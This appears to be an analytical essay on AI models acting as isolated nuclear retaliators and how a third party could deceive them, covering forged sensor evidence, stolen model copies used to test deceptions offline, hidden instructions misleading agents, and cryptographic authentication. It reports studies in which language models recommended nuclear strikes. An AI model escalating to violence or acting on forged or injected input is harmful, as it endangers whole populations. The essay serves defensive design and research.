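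In a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, asked for a single decision each time, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea. For three models, the rate rose when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. C could try to show a copy a similar claim that its state's survival is at risk.

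Neither study included a third party trying to set the other two against each other. Payne leaves crises with more than two parties to future work, and the earlier experiments that Jensen and colleagues review don't appear to have tested a provocateur either. How readily a model would blame the wrong rival therefore remains an open question. An experiment could test this fairly easily by adding a third player that can forge the second player's moves.

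### One forgery and many copies

Lohn points out that an AI system may be less biased than people and still do more damage, because every copy has the same bias, while a large group of people has many different ones. A forgery that fools one of A's copies may therefore fool them all at once. Better wiring wouldn't prevent this, though it would help with sensors that fail together because they share a cable.

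But identical copies of a model don't always give identical answers. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. The answers may often have varied between neighbouring options rather than between peace and nuclear war, but A can't assume that ten copies will all act the same way.

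Whether variety among A's copies helps A depends on whether the copies can confer. Suppose A has ten copies and a forgery has a 10% chance of fooling each one.

| How the copies respond | Chance of a wrongful strike if each can act alone | Chance if six of the ten must agree |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same way | 10% | 10% |
| Independently of one another | 65% | 0.015% |

Variety works extremely well when the copies vote. When each copy is isolated and can fire by itself, variety makes at least one wrongful strike much more likely, because C needs to fool only one of the ten. The average number of wrongful strikes is one whether the copies are identical or varied. But varied copies give C a good chance of setting off one or two, which may be enough to start a war, instead of a small chance of setting off all ten.

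Lohn suggests that developers could reduce shared weaknesses by telling models to vary their approach. That is good advice for A only if the copies can also communicate with one another, and B could then prevent retaliation by cutting those links as well.

### What a captured copy gives away

According to Lohn, an opponent that has captured an AI agent, or has a similar one, could inspect it to find out how it would respond to a provocation. This might resemble the restarts of Mythos 5, in which researchers went back to a chosen moment, changed the evidence and watched whether the model acted differently. C could do the same with a stolen copy.

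Suppose that any one deception has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. C gets only one attempt in the field, but if it has a copy of the AI, it can first test 5,000 deceptions in private, with about a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. That deception may still fail in the field, because the deployed copies will have different locations, sensor records and stored messages. Even if that happens half the time, having a copy raises C's chance of success from 0.1% to about 50%.

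Making the copies less predictable offers only limited protection, because C can test each deception a hundred times and keep one that works nearly every time.

Lohn suggests a better defence. The owner may be able to update the agent so that what the opponent learned is out of date. A can do this if it discovers the theft before C cuts the link, but it can't update copies that are already isolated, so the stolen copy remains an accurate guide to them.

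A stolen copy would be just as useful to B, which could search for the largest attack that the copy would not retaliate against. Lohn thinks that predicting a rival's AI could prevent some miscalculations, but warns that it would also let each side go right up to the limit.

A may even want B to see how the copy works, since B will find A less threatening if it can confirm that the weapons fire only in response to an attack. But the inspectors, or a spy among them, would also learn what to fake or hide, which is the same risk that publishing Perimeter's triggers would have created.

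### Active shields and automatic degradation

In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. He observed that defence had always required weapons that were also useful for attacking. A lock inside an active shield would prevent its use for attack. As Patell and Guest describe it, the lock takes in data about the world and releases the weapon only if they meet an arming condition. The nearest existing device is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It restrains individuals but leaves the state free to fire when it chooses.

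A could put its isolated copy behind a shield, a separate device that can permit a strike but not order one. The copy could then fire only if the shield had also registered an attack. This would protect against a copy that misjudged the evidence, unless the forgery also fooled the shield.

To reassure B, the shields would have to meet demanding conditions. B would need to be able to verify that the locks were real, that A could not remove them and that A was not secretly building weapons without them. Shields would also have to make up a large share of A's arsenal, because A could otherwise strike first with everything else. Finally, the shield would have to be hard to deceive about whether an attack had taken place. Patell and Guest consider the owner and the enemy, who both have a motive to deceive it. The table adds a third party and compares the shield with automatic degradation, in which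 A's own assets lock or fail if A strikes first.

| Device | Who might deceive it | What they want it to register | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active shield | A, planning a first strike | An attack that has not happened | The weapon unlocks |
| Active shield | B, planning an attack | No attack | The weapon stays locked |
| Active shield | C, hoping for a war | An attack that has not happened | The weapon unlocks |
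| Automatic degradation | A, carrying out a first strike | No first strike | A keeps its assets |
| Automatic degradation | B, hoping to weaken A | A first strike that has not happened | A loses its assets |
| Automatic degradation | C, hoping for a war | A first strike that has not happened | A loses its assets and may blame B |

A dishonest owner and a third party both want a shield to accept faked arming conditions as real. Patell and Guest expect each side to argue for conditions that it privately knows how to fake. If side A kept such a flaw for its own use, third party C could exploit it too.

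They suggest that a narrower rule, such as geofencing, would be harder to cheat. Geofencing disables a weapon outside a permitted area or inside a forbidden one. Their example is an American Minuteman III missile that would shut itself down on entering an adversary's airspace, even with its target in range. The weapon would then have to determine its location rather than whether an attack had occurred.

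The first question is easier to answer. It concerns the weapon itself, not the intentions of a foreign government, and the two sides can draw the boundary on a map in advance. Engineers can test the mechanism by carrying it to a known place, but nobody can arrange a real nuclear attack to test whether a shield detects it. An enemy might still falsify the navigation signals, but a weapon can also track its position by measuring its own movements, without outside signals.

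Geofencing would protect well against C. If A's weapons could not enter B's territory, a forged attack might waste some interceptors but could not make A strike B's cities. The same restriction would also prevent A from retaliating against those cities after a real attack by B, so geofencing suits missile defenses but not a retaliatory force.

A simple version of automatic degradation would cut the power to A's military data centres if sensors detected a first strike. A false trigger would not directly start a war, but it could leave A weakened during a crisis. A and B could make a mistake less damaging by agreeing to lock the assets for a limited time instead of destroying them. A temporary lock would also weaken the threat, since an aggressor might be willing to wait it out.

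They would also have to decide whether anyone could stop the process once it had begun. Patell and Guest compare it with the UN Security Council's 2015 arrangement for enforcing the nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions returned automatically after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm could be disastrous without such an override, but a very powerful state might force the override to escape punishment. An override that depends on a message arriving in time has the same weakness as a heartbeat, because C could start the process with false evidence and then block the message.

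### Would a frightened officer do better?

An AI retaliator seems easy to fool, but the alternative is a person in a bunker who may be exhausted and terrified. Lohn notes that AI systems don't get tired or less vigilant, and that they can connect facts from sources that different people would normally handle. Keay, in the RUSI article, expects AI analysts to examine millions of scenarios where a human staff would manage a handful, but wants human judgement to remain central.

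Such a system could have helped with the forged Israeli threat to Pakistan in 2016. A copy that had information that the minister named in the story had left office could have spotted the forgery at once, without contacting anyone.

Wide knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgement. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure and the threat to its survival might be biasing it towards the worst interpretation. Later, in the same scenario against the same opponent, it chose to launch multiple nuclear strikes. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Lohn writes that a system may be more accurate than people yet far less reliable than the parts engineers normally certify for critical equipment. Historically, making AI more capable has also given attackers more ways to deceive it.

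A copy's lack of panic may not be an advantage either. Payne suggests that intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis, and that the reluctance to use nuclear weapons may rest partly on horror at their effects. A terrified officer may misread a radar screen, but fear also gives the officer a reason to wait for another reading before firing. A copy will have such a reason only if A has trained it to wait.

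## Authenticating evidence for a retaliator that nobody can reach

Waiting helps a copy only if it can trust the evidence that arrives in the meantime. Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began working on a similar problem around 1970, when it was designing seismic sensors that could sit unattended in the Soviet Union and report underground nuclear tests. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician there, turned the problem into a general theory of authentication.

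### Sensors on a rival's soil

The United States wanted seismometers inside the Soviet Union because, from far away, a small underground explosion is hard to tell from an earthquake. Sandia could seal the instruments in a borehole, where they would detect anyone digging towards them. But the readings had to leave over lines that the host country controlled, and a host that had just tested a bomb could replace them with readings recorded on a quiet day. Sandia's *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* reports that in the late 1970s, during talks on limiting underground tests, the laboratory fielded an unattended National Seismic Station in less than 18 months.

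The host worried that a sealed foreign box might spy on it. According to a 1985 study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the Soviet Union regarded attempts to verify military activity without disarmament as amounting to espionage. The host therefore wanted to read every message, while the monitoring country wanted to be sure that nobody had altered any.

Encrypting everything would have prevented forgery, but the host could not have read the messages. Sandia's next design sent the readings in plain form, followed by a short authentication code that the station calculated from the readings and a secret key. The host could read the data but couldn't check whether the code contained a hidden message. The monitor could periodically change the key and hand over the old one so that the host could recalculate the old codes, but any hidden message would already have left the country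 by then.

Because the monitor and the station shared a key, the monitor could also invent a record of a nuclear test and accuse the host. A host that really had tested a bomb could claim that the monitor had forged the record, and no outsider could have settled the dispute.

Digital signatures solved this. The station signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to create signatures. The host can check each message before letting it out. If each party also adds a signing key of its own, nobody can forge a record without everyone else's help. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons called this a complete technical solution after nearly two decades of work. It could even persuade an arbiter who had taken no part in collecting the data, and an isolated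 copy is in much the same position.

### Messages hidden in signatures

A signature can carry a hidden message. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces this discovery to 1978, when the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed signatures that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. Simmons realised that the signatures could secretly reveal a silo's number, which takes only ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 silos.

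The trick works when a message can have many valid signatures. A signer that keeps producing signatures until one ends in the right ten bits needs about 1,024 attempts, and the result looks like any other signature. The usual remedy is a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message.

The practical danger is disputed. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that the NSA thought the method worked in theory but would have been easy to prevent. One of the blog's readers doubted that Simmons had remembered the background correctly. But in 1993 Simmons showed that DSA, the algorithm in the new American signature standard, had plenty of room for hidden messages. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* reports that Sandia built a treaty-monitoring module on the same standard.

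B might have good reason to host A's sensors despite the risk of spying. Signed reports that no missile had left B's silos would help protect B from retaliation for something C had done.

### How the test-ban network signs its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is running. Its stations detect vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Sandia recommended authentication at all critical stations and favoured public keys because many countries would share the data. The stations now sign their data before sending them to the International Data Centre in Vienna. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* describes how the radioactivity stations, which send their data by email,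 can attach the signature to each message.

If someone in Vienna altered a reading, anyone with the station's public key could detect the change by checking the signature, but the signature doesn't keep data flowing if the centre goes down. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) identified the centre as a potential single point of failure, and a copy that relied on Vienna would share that weakness.

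### Authentication as a game

Simmons treated authentication as a game in which a forger plays against a sender and receiver who share a key. The forger can send a message of its own, or wait for a genuine one and replace it. The sender and receiver choose their key at random, and the forger knows everything about the system except that key.

Suppose a station can report only "quiet" or "explosion", and adds a tag of a single bit.

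| Secret key | Valid message for "quiet" | Valid message for "explosion" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | quiet-0 | explosion-0 |
| 2 | quiet-0 | explosion-1 |
| 3 | quiet-1 | explosion-0 |
| 4 | quiet-1 | explosion-1 |

Under each key, the receiver accepts two of the four possible messages, so a forger who sends "explosion-0" has a 50% chance of having it accepted. A forger who first intercepts a genuine "quiet-0" can rule out keys 3 and 4, but "explosion-0" is valid under key 1 and not under key 2, so the chance is still 50%.

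The same reasoning gives Simmons's general bound:

*chance of a successful forgery* ≥ *number of valid messages* / *number of possible messages*

A forger can always pick a message at random, and the right-hand side is the chance that the pick is valid. No cipher can reduce the forger's chance of success below that, though a bad one can leave it much higher.

If the station can report 1,000 different readings and adds a 20-bit tag to each, there are 1,000 × 2²⁰ = 1,048,576,000 possible messages, of which 1,000 are valid under any one key. The forger's chance of sending a valid message is therefore at least 1 in 1,048,576.

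That is only the chance for one attempt. If the copy checks 1,000 messages a second, C can try every tag for the same false reading in about 17 and a half minutes, and one of them must work. The copy could check only one message a minute, but C could then use up that limit with junk and block a genuine order to stand down. A longer tag removes the need for this limit, because trying every 128-bit tag at 1,000 a second would take about 10²⁸ years.

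Edgar Gilbert, Jessie MacWilliams and Neil Sloane showed in 1974 that a forger who may either invent a message or replace a real one has a chance of success of at least one over the square root of the number of possible keys. Keeping that chance to 1 in 2²⁰ takes at least 2⁴⁰ possible keys, or 40 secret bits for a single message. Most real systems instead reuse a short key many times and rely on the forger being unable to do the calculations needed to find it.

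### Proving that a message is new

A valid signature stays valid, so C can record a station's signed report of an earthquake, or an order that A signed for an exercise, and send it again years later.

Sandia National Laboratories (2019) described a sensor protocol that puts a rising counter in every signed message. A receiver that has already seen message 500 rejects any repeat of it. But the counter shows only the order of messages, so C could still hold back Monday's readings and deliver them on Tuesday. The copy can prevent this by sending the sensor a fresh random number that the sensor must sign and return with its latest reading. That requires a working link in both directions. A copy that can only listen has to compare the message's timestamp with its own clock.

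A retaliator also needs accurate time to interpret the readings. Seismologists locate an explosion by comparing when its vibrations reach different stations. The fastest waves travel at about 8 kilometres a second through the rock beneath the Earth's crust, so a ten-second clock error changes the estimated distance by about 80 kilometres. Near a border, that error could place the explosion in the wrong country.

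Satellite navigation supplies both time and position, and Galileo, the European system, began an operational service for authenticating its navigation messages in July 2025. Each satellite sends short authentication codes with its data and reveals the key used to make them about 30 seconds later, when it is already using a different key. If a receiver got the data and codes while the key was still secret, nobody else could have made the codes. Each key can be used to calculate the previous one, but calculating the next one is impractical. A digital signature authenticates the start of this chain of keys.

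The receiver must already know the time to within about 30 seconds. If its clock is further behind than that, C can wait for the satellite to reveal the key, use it to forge data, and deliver the data while the copy still treats the key as secret. A quartz clock that drifts by one part in a million would be 30 seconds off after about 347 days of jamming. A small atomic clock would solve that problem.

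Authenticating the data would not stop C from rebroadcasting genuine Galileo signals with a delay. The data would pass every check, but a receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times. A delay of a millionth of a second adds about 300 metres to the apparent distance from the satellite. A copy at a fixed site could notice that it seemed to have moved. A remote sensor should also sign its position, because someone could move a genuine seismometer next to a quarry.

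### Protecting keys and checking software

The sensors in Sandia's 2019 protocol destroy their private keys if they detect tampering. This stops a thief from signing false readings, but it also lets C disable a sensor by drilling into its case. The copy should treat a destroyed key as a sensor failure, not as a sign of attack.

A key identifies a device but doesn't show what software it is running. Remote attestation can check this. When a computer starts, a protected chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it, along with a random number from whoever requested the check. For an AI system, the fingerprint could cover the model's weights, its instructions and the program that runs it. The copy could then compare the fingerprint with a list from A.

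The list will go out of date if A updates its other copies after one loses contact. The isolated copy will not recognise the new fingerprints and may reject genuine copies. A can avoid this by signing each new version, so that the isolated copy accepts any fingerprint with A's signature. But anyone who stole the signing key could pass off their own software as A's.

Attestation also depends on the chip's key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that recovered attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, so a sensor in a field is more exposed to it than a copy in a guarded bunker.

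### Who authorised the sender

Some of the messages the copy receives might come from other AI agents. Suppose an agent at A's backup command post tells the copy that the capital is intact and orders it to hold fire. The copy needs to verify that the agent is A's and that A authorized it to give such an order.

Developers of civilian agents have the same need. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, Tobin South and colleagues (2025) proposed extending the protocols already used to log in to one website with an account from another. One credential identifies the user and another identifies the agent. A third, the delegation token, links the two and sets out what the agent may do. A company that receives a request can then check whose agent sent it and whether the agent is authorized to make it.

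Agents also hand work to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggests tokens whose holders can add restrictions before passing them on but cannot remove any. A's government could authorise its command system to issue any order, and the command system could authorise the backup post to issue only orders to hold fire. The post's agent could then pass on only that authority. The copy could check every link in this chain offline if it had A's public key. A could also let many agents send an order to hold fire but very few send an order to strike, since a wrongful strike does more harm than wrongly holding fire.

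But B might break into any one of those many agents and use it to stop a justified retaliation. The credentials also can't show that an agent is acting sensibly. If hidden instructions in a document have misled A's agent, its messages will still carry a valid token.

The civilian schemes depend on somebody being able to withdraw a token if something goes wrong. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) found that existing systems work well for agents inside one organisation, but much less well for agents that work for long periods or across several organisations. An isolated copy is an extreme case of an agent that works alone for a long time.

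### When news of a stolen key can't arrive

If someone steals a key, its owner normally revokes it by telling everyone to stop trusting it, but A can't tell the isolated copy. Suppose the copy trusts 50 sensors, and each sensor's key has a 1% chance per year of being stolen. The chance that at least one key has been stolen is about 4% after a month without contact and about 40% after a year. As time passes, the copy should trust a single signature less and require signatures from more sensors.

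A could make every key expire after, say, 90 days. A stolen key would then be useless within 90 days, but so would A's own keys. B could jam the link for 90 days and attack once the copy could no longer accept any evidence.

The copy can detect some key thefts by itself. A working sensor never uses the same counter number for two different messages, so if the copy receives two different valid messages numbered 500, either someone else has the key or the sensor is faulty. C can avoid detection by blocking the real sensor's messages, which it may be doing anyway.

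### Ciphers that weaken while the copy is cut off

A key becomes less secure as attackers improve, even if nobody has stolen it. On 6 November 2026, Google DeepMind published two results about RSA, one of the oldest and most widely used signature systems. RSA's security depends on how hard it is to find the two large prime numbers multiplied to make a key. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) explains that the work concerned old 1,024-bit keys, and that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

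AI agents forged a signature without finding the private key, working against a simulated signing device. They repeated an academic experiment from September on the same test key. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that the calculation took the equivalent of 391 years on one processor core, down from 1,380. Most of the reduction came from better code and organisation. Breaking the key directly would take 500,000 to a million core-years. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and finished the calculation in 3.2 days.

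The forger first has to get the device to sign about four billion blocks that the forger chooses. Many systems fill out a block with fixed data before signing it, partly to prevent forgery, but the DeepMind team found that this gives no extra protection if the forger controls about half the block or more. The attack does not work in this form if the device itself condenses the message into a short fingerprint before signing.

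A seismometer that signs one reading a second would take about 127 years to produce four billion signatures, and C would also have to choose the data being signed. A signing server at A's headquarters that accepts any data from the network would be much more exposed. The copy is safer if each of its sensors signs slowly and signs only its own measurements.

DeepMind's second result is a method for attacking many keys of the same length. An attacker does one large calculation that helps with every key of that length, and breaking each additional 1,024-bit key should then take, on average, about one-thirtieth of the computation that earlier methods of this kind need. That figure comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has yet run the method. The result suggests that giving every sensor a different key of the same length offers less protection than it seems to.

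A sensible designer would not give a new retaliator 1,024-bit keys, but military equipment may stay in service for decades (Hurst, 2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*), and the security of newer systems is now in doubt too. On 2 December 2026, American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

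The agencies did not identify the weakened systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Hurst was less sure, because the NSA's older guidance already left those curves out. A day later, Google said that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with one of these curves, P-256. The change starts on 15 March 2027, according to *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), which also reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, presumes a substantial advance against at least one widely used system. Both companies' responses make Valsorda's reading more likely, but neither company says it knows what the discovery was.

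A copy that lost contact on 1 December would have heard none of this. It would go on accepting P-256 signatures, which Galileo's specification allows for its chain of keys. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes the list of algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for, which also includes DSA, the basis of Sandia's treaty module. A could try to send new instructions over a backup channel, but the copy would have to check them with the old algorithm, so C could send false instructions if it can forge signatures in that algorithm.

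A can prepare for this by requiring two signatures based on different kinds of mathematics. A panel of cryptographers recommended combining schemes like this after Anthropic's AI found a theoretical quantum attack on lattices, the structures behind the main post-quantum standards. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, so it has no practical use. If each scheme had a 5% chance of failing during the copy's isolation, and the failures were independent, there would be a 0.25% chance that both would fail. The failures may not be independent, since the same AI systems now search for weaknesses in both schemes.

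Newer schemes can also fail before they enter service. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme. Reducing an effective key size from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

A's government could authenticate its messages with an older method. Before losing contact, it could give the copy a long list of random secret keys and use each key for only one message, as in Simmons's game. No advance in mathematics or computing would help a forger who didn't have the list. At 256 bits per message, one heartbeat a minute for ten years would take about 170 megabytes. But a thief who copied the list could forge every later message, so A would have to guard its own list as carefully as the retaliator's.

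### Agreeing on evidence when some copies lie

If several isolated copies can still reach one another, they can compare evidence, but C may have taken over some of them. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In their example, generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan, although some of them are traitors who may tell different colleagues different things.

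Three copies can't reliably agree if one may be lying and they can't sign their messages. Suppose copy 1 tells copy 2 that its sensors show an attack, but copy 3 tells copy 2 that copy 1 reported no attack. Copy 2 can't tell whether copy 1 gave the other two different reports or copy 3 is lying about what it heard, because copy 2 receives the same messages in both cases.

A fourth copy solves the problem. Copy 1 reports to the other three, they tell one another what they heard, and each goes with the majority. If copy 1 is honest, each of the other honest copies has copy 1's report and one accurate repetition of it, which outvote the liar's false one. If copy 1 is the liar, the other three accurately pass on what they heard, so they all count the same three reports and reach the same answer. In general, agreement despite *f* liars requires at least 3*f* + 1 participants.

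Signatures help because a copy can forward a report but can't change it. If copy 1 sends a signed "attack" message to copy 2 and a signed "no attack" message to copy 3, those two can compare the messages and prove that copy 1 lied. They can then ignore copy 1 and follow a rule they agreed on in advance, such as holding fire. Signatures allow honest copies to agree no matter how many other copies lie.

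This holds only if messages arrive on time. If C can delay them for an unknown period, at least 3*f* + 1 copies are needed again, even with perfect signatures. Each of the *n* copies can wait for only *n* − *f* answers, because the *f* liars may never reply. Any two groups of that size have at least *n* − 2*f* members in common. If those members could all be liars, they could support a strike in one group and oppose it in the other. To rule that out, *n* − 2*f* must be greater than *f*, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

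| What the group needs to do | One liar | Two liars | Three liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, without signatures | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Agree, with signatures and messages that arrive on time | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Agree, with signatures and messages that C can delay | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Have more truthful sensors than lying ones | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Ten copies can therefore tolerate three compromised ones if a strike requires any seven to agree. C can't trigger a strike by taking over three copies, but anyone who cuts off four prevents the other six from authorising one. B could do that just before a real attack.

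Agreement among the copies also doesn't make the evidence true, because one forged radar track may fool all ten. Signing the raw data at each sensor helps more than having the copies sign their conclusions. A captured copy can then withhold a reading but can't alter it, and every other copy can examine the reading for itself. A copy that can't reach the others can still apply the table's last row to its own sensors.

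### What a valid signature leaves open

Signatures can't prevent messages from being blocked, as with the heartbeat. If a sensor's counter jumps from 500 to 620, the copy can detect that it missed 119 messages, but only once message 620 arrives.

Signatures also don't show that an event was what it appeared to be. In September 1993, the US Department of Energy set off about 1,300 tonnes of chemical explosive in a tunnel in Nevada to learn whether seismologists could tell such a blast from a nuclear test. The vibrations closely resembled those from nuclear explosions of similar size nearby. A signed record of the blast would have been authentic and accurate, but an AI retaliator with only seismometers might still have mistaken the blast for a nuclear explosion.

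Simmons had less reason to worry about this, because the host of a test-ban station wanted to hide explosions and nobody expected it to stage one, as C would want to do. Requiring a second kind of sensor would help, as it does in missile warning. The test-ban network's radioactivity stations can show that an explosion was nuclear, but the wind may take days to carry particles to them, and the copy would have to wait for that confirmation.

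Signatures also can't show who set off a real nuclear weapon. Laboratories can sometimes trace a bomb by comparing its debris with samples of nuclear material from known sources. The copy would need someone to collect and analyse the debris, and it could compare the results only with the samples A had on file when the link went down.
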